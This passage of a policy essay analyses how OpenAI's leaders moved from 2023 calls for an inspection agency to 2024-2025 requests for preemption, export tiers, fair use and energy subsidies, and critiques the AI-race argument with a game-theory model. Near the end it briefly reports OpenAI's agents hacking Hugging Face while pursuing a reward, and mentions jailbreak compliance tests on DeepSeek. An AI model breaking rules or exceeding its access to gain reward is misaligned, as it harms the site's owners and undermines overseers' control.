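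Altman did not choose among the models. He wrote that finding the right body was important, but "the bottom line" was that democratic AI had a lead, thanks to a political system that had empowered American companies, entrepreneurs and academics.

Losey, a lawyer who wrote about the op-ed at the end of 2024, says Altman also called dialogue with countries like China critical, even where values diverge. Losey paraphrases freely and does not quote Altman on this point, but the claim is plausible because it matches what Altman had said at Brookings. Axios, Fortune, Business Insider and The Decoder all left it out of their accounts of the op-ed, which suggests that reporters did not consider it one of his main points.

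### What was left of the 2023 position

In the op-ed, Altman did not propose giving any inspector the power to audit projects or restrict their deployment, and he did not repeat his request to the Senate for licences. He also dropped the proposed yearly limit on how fast the most capable systems could improve, which would have been hard to combine with a coalition determined to keep its lead. He no longer invited Chinese researchers to help with alignment.

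Altman may have left out some proposals he still supported, particularly the safety tests he had asked for in May, because a newspaper article has limited space. But he did discuss fiber-optic cables and power plants, which suggests that space was not the only reason.

Altman also changed his account of the danger. The founders had worried about superintelligence no matter who built it. In the op-ed, the harms come from authoritarian governments getting hold of AI. If that is the main danger, American companies have little reason to slow down, and an inspector who treats democratic and authoritarian countries alike is less useful.

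The op-ed kept an IAEA-style body as an option and still treated safety as a matter for global norms. It also repeated Altman's arguments, made since 2023, that AI's benefits should be spread widely and that the United States should lead. It looks like a reversal if compared only with the founders' post and the Beijing speech, but it is much closer to his May 2023 Senate testimony, although it leaves out the licences he proposed there. Its fund to help countries get computing power if they accept American-backed protocols is a practical version of the standards he had hoped to build on US power over the chip supply.

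Altman wrote the op-ed alone. Sutskever, who had signed the 2023 post with him and Brockman, had left OpenAI in May. That summer, the company moved to block access from China to its tools.

### The Axios interview and the first reactions

Altman previewed the op-ed in a phone interview with Axios on 24 July, published the next day. "We need the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world to win here," he said. He complained that Washington was not taking AI seriously enough and urged state governments to do more about data centres, power, water and manufacturing. He said OpenAI would "proudly work with" whoever won November's presidential election, because AI was much more a national issue than a partisan one.

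Altman's demands in the interview were mostly about building. Axios (2024) ran the story in its newsletter that morning under the headline "Sam Altman's China plea." It added its own caution that democracies had to develop AI faster than authoritarian rivals, but with enough care and good enough rules to keep it safe for users.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, responded the day the op-ed appeared in a statement titled *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls but called the safety part of the plan "vaporware", meaning software that is announced but never delivered. He objected that Altman was "not calling for any immediate regulation". Instead, he said, Altman wanted investments that would help his business and made vague suggestions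 about an international organisation that might exist in the distant future. Green-Lowe wanted Congress itself to write rules on safety, bias and privacy.

Altman's article contains a partial answer. Some safety institutes already existed, so governments could have begun linking them within months, and better protection for model weights would make it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model. He had also explained in May why he distrusted detailed rules in legislation, but he was arguing then for giving the job to a regulator with expert staff, and in the op-ed he did not ask Congress to create one. Green-Lowe was right that none of the four measures would have obliged OpenAI to test a model before releasing it, or to hold it back if it failed.

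The Center for AI Policy made a broader accusation in October, claiming in *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) that Altman had stopped asking for safety regulation and now asked for public subsidies for chip factories and data centres. The op-ed largely supports this, although Altman wrote of public-private partnerships and had said in May that he hoped private industry could pay for most of the construction. The group's claim that his interest in existential risk faded after Musk left OpenAI is less fair, since Altman signed the statement on extinction five years later.

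Other critics noticed how well the measures suited OpenAI. The Decoder said Altman's worries about authoritarian AI were reasonable but compared his proposals to a wish list for raising OpenAI's profits. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman was trying to make the AI industry a "national champion", and that every new technology sector asks for subsidies by claiming to be essential to American power. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell pointed out that Altman had not mentioned the climate, despite the electricity his data centres would need. She also found it ironic that he worried about hackers stealing training data from companies like OpenAI, but not about those companies taking it from the people who created it.

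## What did OpenAI ask the US government for in 2025?

In 2025 OpenAI turned the argument of Altman's op-ed into detailed requests. It published an economic plan on 13 January. Lehane sent proposals to the White House on 13 March and 27 October, and Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May. The company asked for protection from state AI laws, the right to train on copyrighted work, public help with data centres and power, and export rules that would open most of the world to American AI. It gave competition with China as a reason for almost all of these requests.

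### The Economic Blueprint

OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint in the final week of Joe Biden's presidency (Nover, 2025), so its intended reader was probably the incoming Trump administration. In his foreword to the 15-page document, *AI in America* (OpenAI, 2025), Lehane compared AI to early cars. In his account, Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of each car with a flag, and the British industry stalled. American officials built roads instead, and the United States came to dominate car-making. Lehane wanted Washington to do the same for AI. He agreed that AI developers should follow "common-sense standards", as drivers do, but he did not mention the federal safety standards that American carmakers have had to meet since the 1960s.

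OpenAI also estimated that global funds held $175 billion to invest in AI projects. It said that if the United States did not attract this money, it would flow to projects backed by China and strengthen the CCP's influence. OpenAI gave no evidence that the money would go to Chinese-backed projects. An investor put off by slow permits in Ohio can build in Norway or Japan, or invest in something other than AI, and the US Treasury had restricted American investment in Chinese AI since 2 January. Lehane repeated the argument in March, when he put the amount at "hundreds of billions of dollars".

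OpenAI proposed that companies that build large language models could volunteer to work with federal agencies on tests for national security risks. In return, the federal government would exempt them from state laws on the same risks, an exemption lawyers call preemption. The states would still experiment with AI in areas such as education and healthcare.

Abroad, OpenAI wanted to share frontier models with allies and limit their export to adversaries. It proposed a Compact for AI that would give allies and partners easier access to capital and supply chains and commit them to common security standards. It also wanted a US-led coalition to work on shared safety standards, which was almost all that remained of the op-ed's fourth measure. OpenAI listed this coalition among its alternatives to "the growing patchwork of state and international regulations", so the shared standards were partly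 a way for American companies to avoid other countries' rules.

### Relief from state laws

Lehane's March letter answered a public request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for ideas for President Trump's AI Action Plan. He first asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws. He counted 781 AI bills already introduced by state legislators that year, and warned that such a patchwork could cause America to lose its lead.

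He wanted the Commerce Department to run a voluntary partnership with AI companies, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute. Companies that joined would get a single "front door" to the government, classified intelligence about threats, and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. He acknowledged that this would take an act of Congress. The only state measure he named was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

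Lehane argued that state laws help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. The same is true of federal laws, and by this reasoning no country could regulate a company that has a foreign competitor. His better arguments were that start-ups struggle to follow many different sets of rules and that only federal agencies have the classified intelligence needed to judge some threats.

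Those arguments support a binding federal standard, but Lehane asked for voluntary federal testing that would exempt participating companies from state rules. He did not say what would happen if a model failed. In 2023 Altman had asked senators for an agency that could take away a company's licence. Congress was not persuaded in 2025, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

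### Three tiers of countries

Lehane's export proposal would have amended a rule that the Biden administration announced the day OpenAI published its blueprint. Under this "AI diffusion rule", 18 allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy advanced American chips without restriction. About 120 other countries faced caps, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could buy none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The rule also controlled the weights of some closed models.

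Lehane wanted to keep three tiers but move many countries up. Tier I would include American allies and any other country that committed to "democratic AI principles" set out by the US government and was unlikely to let American chips leak out. Tier I countries could buy chips and models without national caps. Their data centres could not serve the armed forces or spies of Tier III countries or use Chinese equipment such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and would have to stay under the control of companies based in Tier I. Lehane also wanted Tier I countries to ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy and create security risks.

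Tier II would contain only countries with a history of letting controlled chips reach Tier III countries. Buyers in Tier II could still get advanced chips if they met the Tier I security requirements and added further safeguards, such as hardware features that make diversion harder. A Tier II country could move to Tier I by adopting the democratic principles and enforcing chip controls better.

Tier III, which was China and "a small cohort of countries aligned with the CCP", would get no American AI systems or advanced chips. Lehane suggested extending the controls to chips needed for running models at large scale and for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. He also suggested covering parts for making chips and building data centres.

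An autocracy that guards its chips well fits none of the tiers, because it isn't democratic enough for Tier I and its chip security is too good for Tier II. Lehane also described Tier III as China and every country under a US arms embargo. That includes Haiti, which recognises Taiwan and is hardly aligned with the CCP.

Lehane used two terms from start-up pitches to explain whom America should sell AI to. A company's Total Addressable Market is everyone who might buy its kind of product, and its Serviceable Addressable Market is the part it can realistically serve. For American AI, he defined the total market as "the entire world less the PRC and its few allies", and the serviceable market as the countries that prefer to build AI on "democratic rails". He argued that Washington should get as many of these countries as possible to commit.

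Lehane put no figures on either market, but the total market would cover roughly four-fifths of the world's population. His plan was only partly hawkish. It was at least as strict as Biden's rule towards China but looser for most countries, and OpenAI wanted to sell to far more of them than that rule would have allowed.

### What became of the diffusion rule

The Trump administration scrapped the rule instead of amending it. The Commerce Department said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would repeal the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. The announcement came on 13 May, two days before companies would have had to comply. The department complained that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", a problem that Lehane's plan would have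 reduced but not removed.

The repeal itself took another eighteen months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the May press release was a rule and that the department should have submitted it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury told exporters that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect. The department had meanwhile drafted a rule requiring US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but it withdrew the draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

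The department finally repealed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Lehane got part of what he had asked for, since the department removed the controls on model weights and kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing. It also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared that buyers there would divert them. Lehane had used the same risk to define Tier II. The department also restricted foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, which he had not explicitly asked for.

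He also had some success with his request that Washington coordinate global bans on Huawei's chips. On the day the department dropped the diffusion rule, it issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The version of the announcement on the bureau's website only warns companies of "the risks" of using them.

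### The charge against DeepSeek

Lehane compared DeepSeek with Huawei, the telecoms company that Washington treats as a security threat. He warned against building critical infrastructure on DeepSeek's models because the CCP could force the company to manipulate them. He called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and said it must hand over user data when Chinese law demands it. He also claimed its models more readily explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud, and said this reflected the CCP's attitude to American intellectual property.

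His only linked evidence about DeepSeek was a blog post by the American networking company Cisco. Cisco's researchers had given R1 fifty harmful prompts, and it complied with all of them. They also found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B complied with 96 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86 percent, and OpenAI's newer o1-preview with 26 percent. The test shows that R1 had poor safeguards, as did some leading American models, but it isn't evidence of what the CCP thinks of intellectual property.

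Lehane offered no evidence that the state controlled DeepSeek. The company's known backer was High-Flyer, a private hedge fund co-founded by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Beijing can pressure a private company without owning it, so Lehane's warning that the CCP could compel DeepSeek is much easier to defend than his claim that the state already controls the company.

He was right to worry about the privacy of people who use DeepSeek's app, because the company states in its privacy policy that it stores their data in China. But anyone who runs R1 on their own computers doesn't have to send DeepSeek any data. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, had been offering R1 to its cloud customers since January. Even when the model runs locally, its weights could contain hidden flaws that testers might miss.

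A later government test partly supported Lehane's argument. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This result is a good reason not to use DeepSeek's models for sensitive work, but it is not evidence of state control.

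OpenAI (2025) left DeepSeek out of its public summary of the letter, where it referred to China as the PRC and did not mention the CCP.

### Copyright, construction and government customers

Lehane wanted the government to protect American companies' ability to train models on copyrighted work under fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In January, OpenAI had argued that AI should be able to learn from publicly available information "just like humans do". By March, the company was also presenting this as a matter of national security. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones had no fair use access, "the race for AI is effectively over". He also wanted Washington to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright laws on American companies.

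The argument assumes that without fair use, American companies would have to do without the data, but they could also pay for it. OpenAI already had licences from publishers such as the Associated Press and News Corp. Lehane could answer that nobody can negotiate with the owners of billions of web pages. That is a serious practical problem, but it is about what licences cost and how to arrange them, and is far from showing that America would lose the race.

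For data centres and power plants, he supported federal purchase commitments and guarantees, tax credits, loans and a sovereign wealth fund. He proposed a national programme for transmission lines, fibre and gas pipelines, on the scale of the 1956 interstate highway act. He also suggested exempting some AI projects from environmental review and using the Defense Production Act to give data centres priority for gas turbines and transformers.

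Finally, he wanted federal agencies to buy more AI. He said approving a cloud product for government use took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in business. He suggested that one criterion for faster approval could be whether a vendor's own model ranked in the top 20 on a recognised test, which would have favoured OpenAI. He also asked for faster security clearances for companies like OpenAI and money for custom models trained on classified data.

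| What Lehane requested in March 2025 | The reason he gave that involved China |
|---|---|
| Preemption of state AI laws | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones |
| Looser export rules for most countries, strict ones for China | China will coerce countries into using its AI through the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme |
| Fair use for AI training | Chinese developers will train on copyrighted data whatever the law says |
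| Public support for data centres and power | China can marshal money, energy and talent quickly, and idle funds will go to CCP-backed projects |
| Faster government adoption | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration, security services and military |

### What Lehane left out

Lehane wanted the government to represent American companies' interests in the bodies that write safety and security standards, and to encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth" policies. He did not mention the IAEA, superintelligence, human extinction or any dialogue with China, even though OSTP had invited comments on international collaboration.

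Lehane warned that frontier models could worsen the risk of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and he wanted the government to coordinate standards for testing the models. But only American companies would receive the government's intelligence on these threats. If a Chinese developer came close to building something catastrophic by accident, the plan had no channel for warning it. The plan also would not have required any American company to accept an inspector, though OpenAI's founders had wanted that requirement for every project above their threshold.

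### How other companies answered

Anthropic, Google and Meta also sent OSTP proposals in March. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was as worried about China as OpenAI was, but wanted stricter limits on chips, with buyers in the diffusion rule's middle group allowed fewer chips without a licence. It asked the government to build up its ability to test American and foreign models for national security risks, and did not request preemption. Its complaint about R1 was more specific than OpenAI's: it had found that the model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's bad intentions were obvious.

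Like OpenAI, Google wanted federal preemption and broad freedom to train on copyrighted material. It also objected that the diffusion rule burdened American cloud companies. Meta argued that open-weight models such as its own would help America beat China, and it wanted the administration to declare that training on public data is fair use.

Most of OpenAI's requests were common in the industry, but it stood out for wanting to sort countries partly by their commitment to democratic principles and for describing a named competitor as controlled by a hostile state.

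### Altman's second Senate hearing

On 8 May, five days before the Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, had titled the hearing "Winning the AI Race". Asked how far ahead of China America was, Altman said it was hard to tell, but not by much time. He said he found it hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of state rules, and he wanted a single, light-touch federal framework.

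At the same hearing, Altman said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", which reversed his 2023 request for mandatory safety tests. In 2023 he had raised the fear of China catching up only as a caution about how to design a regulator, but now he was arguing against having that kind of regulator.

Altman also predicted that the cost of AI would eventually converge with the cost of energy. When OpenAI next wrote to OSTP, it focused mainly on energy.

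### The "electron gap"

On 27 October, Lehane (2025) urged the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to close what he called the "electron gap" with China. China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, more than a third of the US grid's total, while the United States added 51. Lehane gave the US figure as "51 GW, or 12%", which is 12 percent of China's addition, although his sentence reads as if it were a share of the world's growth.

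He proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, about twice what the country had managed. OpenAI's Stargate project, a group of large data centres, had nearly seven gigawatts planned.

The comparison is alarming, but on its own it is weak evidence about AI, because China's new power plants also serve factories, homes and electric cars. Chinese AI developers were also short of advanced chips, and extra electricity only partly makes up for that. Lehane's case is stronger if one leaves China out, since American data centres were waiting years for grid connections and transformers, and OpenAI would have needed the power even without a rival.

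To pay for this, he asked the government to widen tax credits to cover AI data centres and to offer grants, loans and loan guarantees to manufacturers of equipment such as transformers. Ten days later, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. The October request does not contradict him, because the guarantees it sought were for manufacturers. The March letter is harder to reconcile with Altman's post, because in it Lehane supported government guarantees to bring capital into AI infrastructure.

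Lehane's language about China softened in October. He no longer mentioned the CCP, authoritarian AI or DeepSeek, and he did not describe American AI as democratic. He now described China mainly as a country that builds power plants quickly and distorts the markets for metals and chip materials. But he wanted the new electricity to "fuel American AI dominance". In his March letter, the word "dominance" had appeared only in the quotation from Trump at the top.

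He again asked for preemption for companies that volunteered to work with the government, this time through CAISI. He now wanted it to cover state rules on the "security and safety" of frontier models, where in March he had written only "security". He added requests for practical help with safety work, such as legal protection for companies that test whether their models can produce child abuse material, and easier export rules for research on chemical and biological risks. He also wanted CAISI to "guard against burdensome international regulations".

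## What does "democratic AI" mean, and does the argument for it hold?

Since 2023 OpenAI's leaders have used "democratic" to describe a way of making decisions, then a group of countries, then a list of freedoms, and most recently wide access to AI. They never announced a change of meaning, but each meaning commits the company to something different.

### How the meaning changed

In a 2023 post, OpenAI's founders said they wanted people around the world to decide democratically what AI systems may do and how they behave by default, with individual users controlling the rest. Taken literally, this would oblige OpenAI to obey public decisions it disliked, and any worldwide vote would include the people of China, about a sixth of humanity. The founders admitted that they did not yet know how to design a way to make these decisions, and promised only to experiment.

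In Altman's July 2024 op-ed, "democratic" described the United States and its allies. OpenAI was now committed to supporting certain governments, which it could do without giving voters anywhere a say over its products.

In March 2025 Lehane defined democratic AI by three principles. The first was a free market with fair competition. The second was that developers and users should be free to direct AI tools as they see fit, but should follow common-sense safety standards and be held accountable when they don't. The third was that governments should not use AI to amass power, control their citizens, or threaten or coerce other states.

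This definition does not include voting. The market principle is easy for OpenAI to follow, but the limit on governments is harder, because the company would have to turn away some paying customers. Read literally, that limit would also restrict what OpenAI can sell to the US government.

When OpenAI (2025) restated the definition in May, it kept the free market, the freedom of users and the ban on governments using AI to "amass control". It no longer mentioned the coercion of other states or the duty of developers and users to answer for breaking the rules. It called its list "examples", so it may only have been abbreviating. In a security document for the same programme, OpenAI wrote of promoting "U.S.-built democratic AI" and said it also aimed to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America.

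By 2026 Altman was talking about "democratisation", meaning that many people can use AI and that no single company or country controls it. In September he told the UN Security Council that no "person or company or country" should get to use the strongest models to force a worldview on the rest of humanity, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. That principle would limit both OpenAI and the United States, so it is hard to reconcile with Lehane's wish for American AI to prevail. Democratisation is also weaker than the 2023 promise in one respect, because a daily ChatGPT user has access to AI but no vote on what it refuses to discuss.

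### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI itself tested the 2025 definition when it began selling democratic AI to governments. On 7 May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that wanted their own version of its Stargate data centres. OpenAI offered to help build data centres in the partner country, supply its citizens with a ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and raise a fund for local start-ups. In return, the partner would invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI hoped for ten projects in the first phase and would coordinate them with the US government.

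OpenAI described the programme as an alternative to authoritarian AI, which governments would use "to consolidate power". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI also needed to expand abroad for its massive investments to pay off.

The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy. On 22 May OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Its partners on the project included Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and the Emirati company G42. The Emirates would also invest in Stargate in the United States. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the whole population would get subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* made the vaguer promise that the Emirates would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT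 nationwide".

OpenAI called the partnership "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". Lehane presented it as a chance to innovate within "democratic rails", according to Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*. Neither phrase explains how a data centre would make an autocracy more democratic. A better justification is that the Emirates would have bought AI from someone anyway, and American suppliers can at least attach conditions.

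There is some evidence for this. Valentin Weber, who studies China's technology exports at the German Council on Foreign Relations, expected the American presence to reduce the use of Chinese technology in the Emirates. He told Computer Weekly, for its article *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence*, that the country had already cut ties with Huawei to satisfy Microsoft, which was investing $1.5 billion in G42. But he also expected Chinese AI to remain in the Emirates' public surveillance systems for some time.

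Critics asked what the Emirati government would do with the American technology. Freedom House had just rated the Emirates among the worst countries in the world for political rights. Jan Völkel, a political scientist at the University of Ottawa, told Computer Weekly that the government had invested in AI partly to watch journalists and its critics online more efficiently, and that he saw no particular reason to expect political improvement.

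Others worried about the localised ChatGPT. In The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations said, "You can't conflate governments and humans." She argued that a company that supplies AI to a government that doesn't protect free expression helps it consolidate control. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked how OpenAI would protect human rights against a government's demands. Executives working on the project reportedly talked about leaving "culturally or religiously sensitive" material out of the Arabic data, which could mean pornography or criticism of the ruling families. In February 2026, after these criticisms, OpenAI published principles on localising ChatGPT.

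In May 2025, OpenAI promised hardware-backed security, strict control over who can access its models, and a risk evaluation before deploying each new model abroad. These safeguards mostly make it harder for spies to steal the model weights, and do much less to protect an Emirati blogger, for example, from a government that is a legitimate customer.

OpenAI has since set clearer limits. In its undated principles for national security partnerships, it concedes that some American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It says that strategic alignment may count in such cases but should not be the only deciding factor, and it refuses to support mass domestic surveillance by any partner. However, it defines this surveillance partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, and it forbids retaliation against people for the "lawful exercise of rights". A government that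 controls its country's laws and courts can authorise its own monitoring and make protest unlawful. The principles also rule out help with gross violations of human rights, which gives OpenAI firmer grounds to refuse the worst requests.

Stargate UAE is easier to defend as a way to draw an important buyer away from China than as democratic AI in Lehane's sense. It may give Emiratis a useful tool, but Lehane's principle was supposed to prevent governments from using AI to control their people, and OpenAI has to trust the UAE's government not to do that.

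### The argument in four claims

Neither Altman nor Lehane set out the case for an American lead as a formal argument. It needs all four of these claims:

1. Whoever leads in AI will shape how the world uses it.
2. People will be freer if the leader is American.
3. The measures OpenAI asks for will preserve the American lead.
4. Racing to keep the lead removes more danger than it adds.

### Does the leader decide how the world uses AI?

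People may mean two different things by leading in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* found many readers in Washington, means having the most capable systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes his prediction that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, means having the most customers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that he wanted the world to run on American technology.

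If AI systems became able to design better AI systems, a few months' lead in capability might grow until nobody could catch up. Otherwise, a lead is harder to keep. Critics of the race metaphor argued in Lawfare that the competition has no finish line and that knowledge about AI leaks quickly.

Lehane gave the critics some evidence. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today will cost $1,000 in three years. An authoritarian government that can't get the best model can soon afford an older one, which may be good enough for censoring posts or recognising faces.

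A lead in capability doesn't guarantee customers either. Computer Weekly found that governments across the Middle East and Asia were using DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama because they could run these models locally. Their data laws prevented them from using OpenAI's services hosted abroad. For these buyers, a local data centre mattered more than a better model, so OpenAI for Countries was a sensible response to a commercial problem.

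### Would an American lead make people freer?

This claim requires only that the United States and its companies would use AI better than the Chinese government would, not that they would use it well. Authoritarian misuse of AI already happens. The Preamble cites a study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* which found that unrest fell in cities after they adopted AI surveillance. DeepSeek's models also operate under Beijing's censorship rules.

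But surveillance technology can weaken a democracy too. The law professor Matthew Tokson argues that automated policing helps any leader who wants to become an autocrat, because machines won't refuse an unlawful order, as soldiers and police officers can. OpenAI accepts the general point, writing that powerful AI in the hands of "any government" risks concentrating power.

American AI will therefore probably do less harm to freedom if its makers and their government insist on conditions. If they sell autocrats the same surveillance tools that foreign companies do, the seller's nationality makes little difference to dissidents.

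### Would OpenAI's measures keep the lead?

OpenAI's 2025 requests ranged from copyright to power lines, and a single argument is unlikely to justify them all. Even people who agree that America must stay ahead disagree about how. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tight limits on chip sales to China. Sacks preferred to have Chinese AI run on American chips rather than give China a reason to make its own. Both argue from the need to stay ahead, so a government can't choose between their policies on that basis alone.

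Another weakness in the case against regulation is its assumption that the rules would slow American developers enough for China to overtake them. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that the safety bill SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Judging that claim would require knowing how many months the required tests would delay American developers and how many months ahead they were.

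One would also need to know what China would do meanwhile. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes President Xi Jinping's April 2025 speech to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership. Xi urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, but he also warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". His government clearly wants to compete, but that doesn't mean it would leave its own developers unregulated.

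### What a race does to safety

The last claim depends on how competitors behave when precautions slow them down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of this behavior.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*. It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

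A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number *µ* describes how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. When *µ* is large, a team gains little by skipping them, because the most able team will probably win anyway. Ability hardly counts when *µ* is close to zero, and the teams abandon all precautions.

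Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows either team's capability. Both begin with a safety level of 0.9. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.9 to it, so it gains 0.009. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a one-point risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts its precautions, and its rival does the same. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where a further cut would bring no net gain and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

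In general, the teams settle on a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.75 reduces the risk in this example from 50 percent to 33 percent, and lowering it to 0.5 eliminates the risk. With five teams and enmity at 1, the risk rises to 80 percent.

The same assumptions show what the two teams could gain from an agreement, and why neither can easily start alone:

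| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster | Chance that each team succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose 0.5, as the race leads them to | 50% | 25% each |
| One chooses complete safety, the other stays at 0.5 | 44% | 12.5% for the careful team, 44% for its rival |
| Both choose complete safety | 0% | 50% each |

If only one team becomes careful, it halves its chance of success and barely lowers the risk of disaster. This is a serious argument against asking one company or one country to stop. But if both become careful, each doubles its chance of success, even though they hate each other as much as the model allows. Each needs a way to check that the other isn't cheating, and the founders' inspection agency was meant to provide it.

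Altman's 2024 claim that there was "no third option" implies a high *e*, while his Beijing speech implies a lower one. In the model, politicians and engineers who come to believe a rival's victory would be catastrophic accept more risk to prevent it.

### What the model leaves out

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real developers. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that precautions slow a team down. Some do, but the alignment methods that make a chatbot safer have also made it more useful. In the model, every team feels the same enmity towards every other, the race ends as soon as one team wins, and no regulator can interfere. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be changed to vary the enmity, make the teams' information fuzzy or let the race unfold over time.

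They also leave out war between the competitors, which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count among the main dangers. Even if the AI were perfectly safe, a country might attack because it feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The other dangers the paper describes are that the United States might lose the race and that humanity might lose control of the winning system.

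There is already some evidence that developers can lose control, though of much weaker systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a case of AI systems breaking rules in pursuit of a reward.

In the model's example, the risk rises from 50 percent to 67 percent if both teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close takes fewer safety precautions. This is a problem for supporters of inspection, since an agency that published each team's progress but couldn't enforce any safety standard might increase the risk.

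### Is there a race with China?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has criticised the race narrative since at least 2017. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) examined the risks of race rhetoric and explored ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", and he fears that people could make it come true by acting on it.

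*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer version of this criticism. According to that passage, almost everyone who promotes the strong version of the race is in the West, many of them stand to profit from it, and the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

The evidence about China comes from a Transformer article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, so it isn't independent support, but it is fairly specific. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for applying AI across the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a state-led attempt to build AGI would probably require. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion,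 while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have nevertheless said that they want to build AGI. Chinese companies also have fewer advanced chips, which partly explains their smaller spending, so that spending is an imperfect measure of their ambition. Calling the competition as a whole a "fiction" is therefore too strong, but the word fits the claim that Beijing is already making an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues write more cautiously that China "does not yet appear bent" on such a race.

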